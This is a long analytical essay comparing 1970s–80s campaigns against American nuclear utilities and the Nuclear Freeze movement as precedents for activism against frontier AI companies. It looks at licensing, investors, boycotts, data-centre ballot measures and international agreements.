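Kitschelt's explanation does not completely exclude ownership, though. A state that owns the electricity company and can direct credit to it has more control over the economy, which is part of what he means by capacity. State ownership may have helped the French government keep building reactors despite protests. Sweden and West Germany had both public and private reactor owners, so they cannot show whether ownership made a difference. With only four countries, many other differences could also explain the delays.

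Kitschelt's categories are also open to dispute. He treats going to court as working within the system, a description that Hilson re-examines in *Critiquing Kitschelt*. German opponents used the courts heavily, though Kitschelt calls the German system closed.

Kolb compared 18 countries by the share of planned reactors that each had failed to build or keep before the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Conflict within the political elite predicted this share best. The strength of the protest movement made no clear difference by itself. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy* similarly finds that neither large protests nor hostile public opinion was enough to change policy. Open political institutions predicted failure to complete the programme only after Kolb left out four countries that had never introduced nuclear power. He suggests that governments could easily drop their plans when they had invested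 little money, but that once they had invested heavily, opponents needed institutions that let them obstruct construction.

Kolb's measure is seriously flawed for this purpose because it counts reactors that utilities cancelled over low demand alongside those that opponents stopped, which makes the American movement look more powerful than it was. Kolb also classes West Germany's institutions as open, partly because he counts federalism and strong courts as openness, while Kitschelt counts them as limits on the state's capacity. Kolb and Kitschelt agree that divided authority helped opponents but label it differently.

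Kolb reports that earlier comparative research found no effect of state involvement in the electricity industry. He judges that the anti-nuclear movement failed in Japan and Belgium, where private companies supplied most of the electricity, and in France and Britain, where the state did. He considers it relatively successful in Italy, which had a state monopoly, and in the United States. In Austria, publicly owned utilities finished a reactor at Zwentendorf in 1978, but a national referendum stopped them from starting it. These comparisons are crude, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that private owners were generally easier to move.

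The amount of money already invested may matter more than who invested it. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) suggests that universities are likely to give way to public pressure more readily than large companies that have invested heavily in AI. It draws on two cancelled experiments in reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. In the clearer case, Harvard's advisers put a test in Sweden on hold about a month after Indigenous and environmental groups demanded its cancellation. Harrison has taken part in AI protests and spent only a few hours on each historical case, so this is only a hypothesis. But it fits Kolb's explanation and suggests that a company in the middle of a large investment may be a particularly difficult target.

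### Which weaknesses came with private ownership

The utilities were exposed to licensing disputes mainly because of American regulation. TVA, the Washington consortium and Sacramento's utility were publicly owned, but they needed federal licences just as PSNH did, and opponents could demand hearings on them. Suffolk County could also have refused to plan an evacuation for a public agency's reactor. A private utility in Japan was less exposed to such obstruction than a publicly owned one in the United States.

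Dependence on lenders is more closely tied to ownership, because private utilities had to borrow without a government guarantee. TVA and Électricité de France had national governments behind them, so lenders had little reason to fear default. But public utilities could have the same weakness. The Washington consortium was public and still ran out of money for the two reactors that lacked federal backing.

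Having shareholders made private utilities easier to pressure in one respect. State commissions could make shareholders bear the cost of bad decisions, while the publicly owned TVA could only pass it on to customers. New York could give LILCO's owners a choice between a takeover and a financial recovery, which it could not have done with a public agency that had no shareholders.

This weakness helped opponents only when regulators or politicians were willing to use it. The threat of losses could also make managers more determined to finish a plant, as at Seabrook. Private ownership also denied residents the kind of vote that closed Rancho Seco. This evidence suggests that private ownership exposed utilities to particular financial threats but did not make them easier to move in general.

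## The argument that utility campaigns are a closer precedent than campaigns against the bomb

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually begin with the size of the danger. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* quotes a 2023 statement, signed by most of the major figures in the field, that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A reactor accident might kill thousands of people and leave a region uninhabitable, but few opponents of reactors thought one could end humanity. If the best precedent is the one with the most similar danger, it is clearly the campaigns against nuclear weapons.

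A campaigner choosing between a lawsuit, a ballot measure and a march needs a comparison other than the campaigns against the bomb, because the number of people a technology might kill does not determine whether a lawsuit can delay it.

### What makes a precedent close

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* lists the usual textbook guidelines for judging an analogy. Some only involve counting similarities and differences. The more useful ones here are that an analogy is stronger if it involves causes, and that a similarity counts only if it is relevant to the conclusion. For example, having the same colour and having the same length work the same way logically. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but nobody would conclude that lines of the same length are too. The entry adds that nobody has found an acceptable general rule for drawing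 conclusions from analogies, so people have to judge each one on its facts.

The features of a precedent that matter to a campaign are the ones that produced the result. LILCO gave up Shoreham because it was paying interest on a reactor it could not use and because New York controlled its prices. Neither weakness had anything to do with radiation. How closely an AI company matches LILCO therefore depends on whether it has similar debts and a similar regulator, not on how dangerous its models are.

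Even if AI companies were like utilities in every relevant way, the precedent could still be discouraging. Campaigners would have to learn from the failure to stop the Seabrook reactor from opening, as well as from the closure of Shoreham.

### Harrison's framework

Harrison compared technologies by two sets of features. "Drivers" are the forces behind a technology's development, namely who is building it and its scientific, strategic, commercial and public value. "Motivations for restraint" are the reasons people want to stop it. They include whether the harm is present or future, whether it could be catastrophic, whether some event has already demonstrated it, and what benefits the public would give up.

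Harrison rejected the common comparison between AI and general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the printing press because individual inventors developed those technologies, whereas a handful of very large companies are building frontier AI while the United States and China compete.

Harrison's example of nuclear power was Germany, not Seabrook or Shoreham. The table applies some of the same criteria to the American cases.

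| | American reactors | American nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | Mostly private utilities | The federal government, through contractors | Private companies |
| Commercial value | Electricity sales at regulated prices | Contracts with a single customer | Sales to businesses and the public |
| Strategic value | Less dependence on oil | Central to rivalry with the Soviet Union | Important in rivalry with China |
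| Harm that opponents fear | Accidents, mainly affecting one region | Nuclear war | Many harms, from lost jobs to extinction |
| Event that demonstrated the danger | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 1945 | None comparable when Harrison wrote in 2023 |

AI is more like reactors than weapons in who builds it and how it earns money, but more like weapons in its strategic value and the worst harm that people fear. Harrison thought that AI protesters' motives were closer to those of weapons protesters, but suggested that drivers might matter more than motives. That suggestion only partly supports treating the reactor campaigns as the closer precedent, because strategic value, where AI is more like weapons, is also a driver.

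Harrison also estimated how much protest raised the chance of each outcome: 20 to 40 percentage points for Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 5 to 15 for the treaties that followed, and 10 to 30 for Germany's decision to close its reactors. If Germany would have had a 40 per cent chance of closing them without protests, for example, the estimate implies that protests raised it to between 50 and 70 per cent.

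Harrison calls these ranges confidence intervals, but they are personal judgements, not calculated estimates. They overlap too much to show which kind of campaign was more effective. They do support the more modest claim that protest plausibly mattered in several cases where a technology had powerful commercial or military backing.

The German case also gives weaker support than it first appears to for treating utility campaigns as the closer precedent. A 2010 law had extended the life of Germany's reactors, offering their owners about €73 billion in extra profits. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, mass protests broke out and the Green party threatened to win state elections, so Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension and parliament then voted to close the reactors. Several energy companies sued for compensation. The campaign beat private companies through national politics,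 not by making the reactors impossible to finance or license.

### The argument in premises

The case for the utility campaigns as the closer precedent can be put in four steps:

1. Private companies decide whether to build frontier AI.
2. Campaigns change a decision by affecting what the decision-maker needs from other people.
3. AI companies, like utilities, need things from customers, investors and local governments that a nuclear weapons programme does not.
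4. Methods that campaigners used against utilities should therefore transfer to AI companies better than methods they used against nuclear weapons.

This argument is a reconstruction, although parts of it have been published. The emphasis on who is building the technology comes from Harrison. Most of the second and third premises come from *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in Transformer, a publication about AI. The article argues that AI companies "are still businesses" and that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over large corporations. It also describes an international treaty to pause AI as relatively unattainable. Neither work compares the American utility campaigns with the Freeze.

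Public utilities with the same needs also gave up reactors, so private ownership matters less to the argument than it may seem. An AI company would resemble PSNH or LILCO because it needed something that others could refuse to provide, not because it had shareholders.

### What the Freeze achieved

In December 1979 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg spoke to a meeting of peace groups that had been asking the United States to stop making nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, reports that she told them most Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop too. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", published the next April, asked both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carried them.

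Lovely considers the simplicity of this demand one of its main strengths. Earlier campaigns against single weapons had involved technical arguments and asked the United States to act alone. Forsberg's proposal avoided both problems and attracted retired admirals, labour unions and Catholic bishops as well as pacifists.

The movement first won local votes. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people joined a march and rally in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn, about a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze, which was on the ballot in ten states and dozens of cities and counties. It won in nine of the states. This was then the country's largest referendum on a single issue. Support averaged 72 per cent across five polls in 1983.

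The movement against nuclear reactors lost its state ballot measures in 1976 and never had as much national support as the campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze. But although the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, the Senate defeated a similar one, and the United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze.

Historians disagree about how much the movement changed policy. Wittner points out that Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement that earlier presidents negotiated. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, he began saying that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought, and told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." In the autumn of 1983 he told George Shultz, his secretary of state, that if arms control remained an issue he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons.

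Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985, met peace movement leaders and adopted some of their ideas. In 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. Freeman argues in *Dreams for a Decade* that activists, along with leaders who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, helped shift negotiations from limiting arsenals to reducing them.

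Griffith (2025), in a review of *Dreams for a Decade*, considers this exaggerated. Reagan's negotiators sought to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, not freeze them. The United States put hundreds of new missiles in Western Europe despite the movement's opposition, and later traded them for the removal of the Soviet ones. If Griffith is right, a freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and given the Americans less to bargain with.

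Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, also thinks Wittner gives the movement too much credit. The White House treated the Freeze as a threat to Reagan's electoral coalition and used issues such as abortion and school prayer to win religious supporters away from the movement. The arms build-up continued. Peterson also links the Freeze's popularity to the recession, during which Reagan's approval rating fell from 60 to 35 per cent. Some voters may have objected as much to military spending during cuts to social programmes as to the weapons themselves.

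Another explanation is Reagan's own fears. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* describes Beth Fischer's argument that he had a genuine change of heart in late 1983. That September the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. Reagan also received a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war, and a television film, *The Day After*, showed what such a war would do to the United States. Fischer found this explanation more convincing than the theory that he was moderating his policy for the 1984 election.

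There is fairly good evidence that the movement influenced what Reagan said in 1982. He changed his language within weeks of the resolution, and his administration took the political threat seriously. *The SDI, a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement* describes an interdepartmental group that the White House set up to counter the campaign. The movement's influence on the 1987 treaty is much harder to establish. By then the movement had declined, Gorbachev had taken power, and Reagan had become eager to negotiate, perhaps for reasons of his own.

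The INF Treaty came more than five years after the Central Park rally, and by then neither Washington nor Moscow had accepted the marchers' main demand. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a page promoting a walkout on 20 October 2026, gives a simpler account, in which a million people filled Central Park and the two governments then "stepped back from the brink".

### Persuasion without leverage

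Fischer's account also challenges the second premise. A film and a military briefing did not deprive Reagan of money, permission or votes. If they changed his mind, campaigners may sometimes influence a decision by changing what the decision-maker believes, even when they have nothing to withhold.

The leaders of AI companies may be more open to this kind of persuasion than utility managers were. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. The same month, according to Fight for the Future's *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the heads of major AI companies called for a "pause". PSNH's managers never said anything similar about Seabrook.

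But a manager who believes development is too fast may still think that slowing down alone would only help a competitor. Protesters outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 took account of this by asking company heads to commit to a pause if everyone else did the same. Persuasion can help obtain such a promise, but somebody still has to get the other companies to agree and check that they comply. The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that only leverage works. A weaker version, that campaigners usually need leverage when the decision-maker has a lot to lose by agreeing, fits both the utilities and Reagan's first-term arms build-up.

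### Who controls a frontier AI company

The first premise is less secure now that the American government intervenes directly in AI companies' decisions. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice, even though an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

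In a separate dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 in September, although a California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

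These cases show that an AI company's managers do not always have the final say over what it builds or sells, but the company is still not a weapons programme. Anthropic developed its models without being ordered to, and the government then blocked their release for 19 days. That is closer to what the NRC could do to a utility than to a president ordering warheads. In the Pentagon dispute, the government acted as a customer that disliked its supplier's terms, and the company could still refuse, though refusing had consequences.

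The objection would become much stronger if the government started protecting AI development from its opponents. The NRC did this for reactors when it rewrote its evacuation rules so that local governments could no longer block a licence. A government that considered AI essential to national defence might override local refusals, finance the work itself or order a reluctant company to continue. The more it did so, the less campaigners could achieve by pressuring the company, and the closer a precedent the weapons campaigns would become.

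### What a weapons programme needs from others

Nuclear weapons programmes also depend on other people, so the third premise is false if taken literally. In December 1982 Congress held up money to manufacture Reagan's new MX missile. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) credited the Freeze with stimulating what they called the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history, although Congress had not cancelled the missile. Harrison recounts that protests in Kazakhstan, then part of the Soviet Union, forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests scheduled for 1989. The test site closed two years later.

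Weapons programmes also needed private contractors. Multinational Monitor interviewed Kathryn Mulvey of Infact, a group that campaigns against corporate abuses, about its boycott of General Electric, which made parts for nuclear weapons. Infact launched the boycott on 12 June 1986, four years to the day after the 1982 march in New York. In November 1992 General Electric agreed to sell Martin Marietta the division that made the parts for $3.05 billion. Infact ended the boycott the following April, when General Electric completed its exit.

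Burch (1993), in *General Electric on parole*, treated the sale as a victory for the boycott, while General Electric called it a business decision. One of the boycott's leaders, writing in Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Compelling a Corporation to End Its Involvement in Nuclear Weapons Production*, says four million Americans were taking part by 1990.

There is good evidence for the company's explanation. *Aerospace Unit Sale Illustrates GE's Modus Operandi* (Kramer, 1992) quotes observers who said the sale was entirely consistent with General Electric's management philosophy, since the company regularly sold businesses that did not meet its criteria. Military spending was also falling after the Cold War, and an analyst quoted in *Martin Marietta Buying GE Aerospace Unit* said many companies were responding by either leaving the industry or buying a larger share of it. The boycott may have made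 General Electric more willing to leave, but it is not clear that the company would have stayed without it.

The MX vote and the boycott show that campaigners could put pressure on a weapons programme's money and suppliers. The important difference from the utility campaigns is who had the power to refuse. By November 1983 more than 370 city councils, 71 county councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had endorsed the Freeze. These endorsements helped show public support, but they did not stop the government from building a single warhead. The New Jersey ballot question, reproduced in Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, passed in every county but was also non-binding.

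Suffolk was only one county, but its refusal helped keep a finished reactor idle for years. The best evidence that utility campaigns are the closer precedent is that local opponents of a reactor sometimes controlled something its owner needed, while local supporters of the Freeze had to persuade national politicians to act for them.

The third premise should therefore be that utilities needed more from local governments, customers and lenders than a weapons programme did. Whether AI companies do too depends on their permits, finances and sites, but Axios' *The new existential threat to AI* (2026) reports that AI executives already fear local opposition to data centres will limit their computing power.

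### When a rival can take over the work

Even if AI companies and utilities had the same needs, stopping one AI company might achieve less than stopping one reactor. Once LILCO gave up the Shoreham plant, the people living near it no longer faced an accident there, regardless of what happened at other reactors.

Suppose four planned reactors each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident. Cancelling one reduces the expected number of accidents from 0.04 to 0.03, and the people near that reactor benefit most. Now suppose four companies will complete a dangerous AI model after 12, 13, 15 and 18 months, and the harm will spread worldwide as soon as any of them succeeds. Stopping the fastest company postpones the harm by only one month, and stopping the fastest two postpones it by three.

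This example assumes that the remaining companies keep the same pace. They might slow down if they had been learning from the leader, or speed up if they hired its researchers and won its customers. If the leader had been the most careful developer, stopping it could make the result more dangerous. The General Electric sale shows how easily work can move to another company, since Martin Marietta took over the division.

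Substitution is a less serious problem for some harms from AI. A company that changes how its chatbot treats children protects its own users immediately, and a town that refuses a data centre avoids the noise and water use even if the company builds elsewhere. The problem is most serious for people who want to prevent anyone from developing a particular capability.

A local victory can also encourage further activism. SDA Bocconi's *Corporate decisions and local activism*, a summary of research on the anti-nuclear movement, reports that cancelling a proposed reactor emboldened activists and led to more protests. When a company completed a reactor, local mobilisation declined, but activism on other issues increased. If the same happened with AI, campaigners who stopped one company might find it easier to stop the next. But they would have to stop it quickly, because it could catch up in months,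 and victories in the United States would not necessarily encourage campaigners in China.

The AI industry answers calls for restraint in the United States mainly by pointing to rivalry with China. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* describes a political fund of more than $100 million that defends the growth of AI as critical to countering China. Opponents of the Freeze made similar arguments about the Soviet Union. In March 1982 Reagan said that a freeze would preserve a Soviet advantage and leave the United States open to attack.

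Forsberg designed her demand for a mutual freeze to meet this objection. People who think an American halt would let China take the lead have the same reason to ask both countries to stop. The protesters' request to Anthropic follows Forsberg's reasoning but applies it to companies instead of governments. Campaigners against Seabrook did not have to promise PSNH that other utilities would stop building too.

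Countries have sometimes given up strategic technologies without waiting for a rival to do the same. Harrison cites Sweden, which was able to build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s but formally abandoned its programme in 1968 after public opinion turned against it. Swedish leaders also thought that a small arsenal would be expensive and might draw the country into a war. Sweden shows that rivalry does not always keep a country from stopping, but it is weak evidence about whether the United States or China would stop alone, because a leading AI power would be giving up much more.

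### How the answer depends on the demand

The utility campaigns are the closer precedent for campaigners who want to change how one company behaves. The company's managers can grant what campaigners ask for themselves, and the demand can succeed even if competitors act differently. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes hunger strikers who directed their demands at AI companies rather than governments, including Michaël Trazzi, who spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Trazzi thought pressuring a company required coming back every day and being annoying. The experience at Seabrook suggests that a company can tolerate this for years if the protest does not affect its finances or permits.

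National rules would apply to every American company, so one developer could not simply take over another's work. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that in October the campaign group Guardrails Action warned candidates they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation.

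The Freeze is a better example than the reactor campaigns of how to win a national majority across party lines, and its supporters got a resolution through the House. Opponents of reactors did worse in Congress, where they failed to save the old evacuation rules, but they had more success winning binding rules from the states. The laws they won in California and New Hampshire affected what a utility could build or how it could pay for it, whereas a vote for the Freeze only advised the government.

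National rules would still leave foreign developers free to continue, and some campaigners have tried to address this in their proposals. Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger controls on AI, published a platform that also includes export controls and visa restrictions, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). Export controls might slow foreign developers while American ones faced new rules, but they could also make foreign governments less willing to negotiate.

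The Freeze is clearly a closer precedent for an international halt. Governments would have to make the agreement, and each would want evidence that the others were keeping to it. Local planning disputes and regulated electricity prices offer little guidance on how to reach or verify such an agreement. Pressure on companies could still help if it led their leaders to support a treaty or gave governments more time to negotiate one, but it could not replace the treaty.

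The Freeze is not a very encouraging model for this, though. Rothman quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called it "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity", and even supporters of arms control had doubts. The National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control* records that some of them thought a freeze would take many years to negotiate, despite its apparent simplicity, and would distract from better proposals. Others shared those doubts but endorsed it as a way to push Reagan back into negotiations. The 1987 treaty came with unprecedented on-site inspections, and it covered missiles that inspectors could count. An agreement to halt AI would need its own way to detect any secret work by a company or government.

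## Whether AI companies depend on permits, customers, lenders and sites as utilities did

Opponents of Seabrook and Shoreham had leverage because the owners needed licences, money and help with evacuations from other people. Frontier AI companies also depend on others, but mostly on different people, and they can often turn to someone else if refused.

| What the developer needs | A utility with a reactor | An AI company in late 2026 | How close the match is |
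|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Two federal licences, with hearings that opponents could join | No licence for models, only a confidential and nominally voluntary review | Poor |
| Customers | Households that could not leave, at prices a commission set | Users who can switch, at prices the company sets | Poor, except over electricity bills |
| Capital | Heavy borrowing, with state approval for new securities | Heavy reliance on investors, with no such approval | Similar need, but harder for outsiders to exploit |
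| Sites | One plant that could not move | Many data centres, which local governments can refuse | Good, but companies can build elsewhere |

### A review that outsiders cannot join

No federal law requires a company to get a licence before it trains or releases an AI model. The nearest equivalent is a voluntary framework that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency decides, based on classified tests, which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

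Trump's order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. In July the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted that the administration had not published the framework's procedures, standards or definitions. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal research institute, reports that the administration finished the framework in early August and kept it secret. In October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covered among the unknowns.

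A group could not contest a model as the League of Women Voters contested the Byron reactor. The government does not have to announce that a company has submitted a model, no board hears objections, and the company does not have to prove anything in public. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. Opponents could still sue under some other law, but the citizens' committee in *Calvert Cliffs* won because Congress had told the regulator to consider environmental harm. Congress has given no agency a similar duty for AI models.

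Companies may still need the government's permission in practice, as Anthropic found when the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models in June. The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The libertarian Cato Institute objects that nobody outside the White House can question its decisions. Days after Trump signed the order, Heath (2026) similarly argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that it relied on broad executive discretion and avoided the usual rule-making.

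This makes a campaign over model releases more like a campaign against nuclear weapons. Opponents can't make the government hear their evidence, so they have to persuade the president or Congress. A new law could change that. The Cato Institute wants Congress to replace the present arrangement with rules set by statute, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Congress define each agency's role and put a civilian centre in charge of testing. Neither change would help opponents much unless the law also gave them a hearing. Unlike reactor licensing, a licensing law for models might also face a First Amendment challenge, because courts could treat a model's code as protected speech.

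In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each AI company commit not to pass certain levels of capability until it could understand and monitor its models better. He proposed measuring capability partly by pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before it is trained to be an assistant. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss figures and discussing the measure's drawbacks. A company that adopted such a limit would be making a promise, and outsiders could publicise a breach, but the promise would not give them the power to refuse the company anything.

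Delay would also affect AI companies differently. LILCO had nothing to sell from Shoreham while it waited for a licence, but an AI company that waits 30 days to release a model can keep selling its older ones. It risks losing customers to a competitor that releases first, so a delay that applied equally to every company would hurt each much less.

### Customers who can leave

Unlike PSNH's household customers, someone who dislikes OpenAI can cancel a subscription and use a rival's model the same day. A large business can usually switch too, though it may take longer.

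A boycott of an AI company would therefore be easier to start, but it would have to be very large to matter financially. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). Losing the customers who supplied 5 per cent of that would cut revenue by $2.5 billion a year, which is less than the company was already losing each month. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) put its adjusted operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion, or about $3.6 billion a month.

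Investors might react more strongly than these figures suggest, because they are paying for growth. Fortune also reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely changed in two months, though the company says it is growing rapidly. A boycott that turned slow growth into a decline could make its next fundraising round harder. But people who left OpenAI for Anthropic or Google would still be paying for frontier AI. A boycott therefore suits campaigners who want to change one company's behaviour much better than those who want to slow the whole industry.

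State commissions and legislatures could also limit what a utility charged its customers for a reactor, as they did with Shoreham and Seabrook. No regulator sets OpenAI's subscription prices or reviews whether it spent its money prudently. But an AI company has no guaranteed return, and if it builds too much, it cannot ask a commission to make its customers pay, so its investors carry a risk that utilities could often pass on.

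### Investors and lenders

AI companies depend on outside money at least as heavily as PSNH did. In the third quarter, OpenAI had $10 billion of revenue and a $10.9 billion adjusted loss, so its revenue covered slightly less than half of its adjusted operating costs. In 1980, PSNH took in only $5 million of cash from its operations and spent $281 million on construction and dividends. OpenAI's figures cover running costs and PSNH's mostly cover construction, so they aren't equivalent, but both companies would have had to cut back sharply if investors had stopped supplying money.

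AI companies differ from the utilities in how willing investors are to fund them. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 with a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the largest initial public offering on record (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). The shares closed 17 per cent higher on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, and Anthropic had sold only about 5 per cent of its stock. PSNH, by contrast, had to pay 17 per cent interest when it borrowed in 1984.

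Protest would have made little difference to a sale that size. King and Soule found an average shortfall of 1.03 per cent around a protest. If Anthropic had sold its shares for that much less, it would still have raised more than $80 billion, about $840 million less than it did. Ordinary trading moved the price far more. The shares fell below $83 within a week and were about 45 per cent above $83 on 4 December, according to two Fortune articles published that month.

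Anthropic would keep the money it has already raised if its share price later fell, but its next share sale would be more expensive, and it might find it harder to recruit staff with shares. As a public company, Anthropic has to publish accounts and disclose serious risks to its business, which gives campaigners more information than they had when it was private.

PSNH also needed its state commission's approval to sell securities, and the commission could restrict how PSNH spent the money. Federal securities regulators checked what Anthropic told investors, but it was not their job to decide whether Anthropic should spend the money it raised on more powerful models.

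PSNH was also unusually exposed because Seabrook made up most of its assets. An AI company can lose one data centre without losing most of its business, and it often rents computing power from another company that did the borrowing. Campaigners who want to pressure lenders may therefore find a single data-centre project an easier target than Anthropic or OpenAI.

In July 2026 the city council of Clarksville, Arkansas, approved industrial development bonds for a data centre owned by the company Serverfarm, and residents who opposed the plan collected enough signatures to force a public vote. The plan covered up to $50 billion for equipment and improvements and $5 billion for land (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). In such arrangements, the city usually owns the property on paper and leases it to the company, whose rent repays the bonds.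 The company pays an agreed amount instead of ordinary property tax.

On 1 December Clarksville's voters approved the bonds. *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026) reported that the project was already under construction. The vote resembled the New Hampshire legislature's decision on bonds for PSNH in 1981, except that the opponents lost. But rejecting the bonds would not have banned the data centre, and its owner could have looked for other financing.

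### Votes against data centres

Data centres are the closest thing the AI industry has to power stations. They are expensive buildings full of the chips that companies use to train and run their models. They need land, large amounts of electricity and often water, and local governments can usually refuse them through zoning.

Opponents of data centres have won nearly every public vote on them. McCauley, writing for Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections, counted 47 ballot measures on data centres in 2026 up to 13 November, and voters chose to limit development in 46 of them. On election day, 3 November, they did so in 40 of 41, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. Adding the two Clarksville votes brings the year's total to 46 of 49. Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, will vote later this month.

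The 40 results on election day differed a lot in strength. Voters approved five full bans and 12 partial ones, most of them in Ohio, and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Several of the partial bans cover only data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Another seven successful measures included new zoning rules and requirements for a public vote on large projects. In the remaining 13 results, voters rejected proposals that favoured data centres. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding.

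Some of these votes affected particular projects. Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four proposals to rezone residential land for industry, which would have allowed data centres there. In Ashville, Ohio, voters rejected the terms guiding the village's negotiations with the developer EdgeConneX. Janesville, Wisconsin, now requires a public vote before anyone spends more than $450 million on a former car plant proposed for a data centre. Other towns banned data centres before anyone had started building one. The headline of Mahoney (2026), *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, overstates the result, because many of the measures did not concern a specific project.

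Suffolk County withdrew its help at Shoreham after LILCO had spent most of the money, so each further month of delay was expensive. If a vote bans a data centre before construction, the developer has spent little and can leave. The ban stops that data centre more reliably than anything opponents did at Seabrook, but it puts much less financial pressure on the company.

Harwood, North Dakota, was one of the exceptions. Its voters rejected, by 325 to 105, a measure to add public hearings and expert reviews for large developments. The town had already approved a multibillion-dollar data centre for the company Applied Digital, which the measure would not have affected. In *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026), the mayor said the result was not simply a referendum on data centres. Projects were already going ahead in both Harwood and Clarksville.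 Two small towns are weak evidence, but residents may be less willing to refuse a data centre once they expect jobs or tax payments from it.

These votes are also a poor sample of national opinion. The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, and measures reach the ballot mainly where people are angry enough to put them there. A Bowling Green State University poll in October provides better evidence. It found that 71 per cent of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reported the poll and noted that Ohio already has more than 200 operating data centres.

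State governments could do much more than towns. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium earlier in 2026, and opponents elsewhere then turned to local ballots, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Her elected successor, Hannah Pingree, has called for a pause, as has Georgia's incoming governor, Keisha Lance Bottoms. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, urged her opponent during the campaign to halt construction until the legislature could pass restrictions. Ruddock (2026) collected these statements in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot — and They Lost Everywhere*, an article that a media-reform group republished. She cautions that voters also had many other reasons to choose these candidates.

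### What the opponents want

Most of the complaints are about the data centres themselves. Trapnell lists water, electricity, noise and land use, while Mahoney emphasises pollution and the cost of power. *Where Opposition to Data Centers and Renewable Energy Projects Converge* (Gearino, 2026) connects rural resistance to data centres with resistance to wind and solar farms. Someone who opposes both is probably not trying to prevent superintelligence. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) does include the economic effects of AI among voters' concerns, alongside energy bills, land use and local control.

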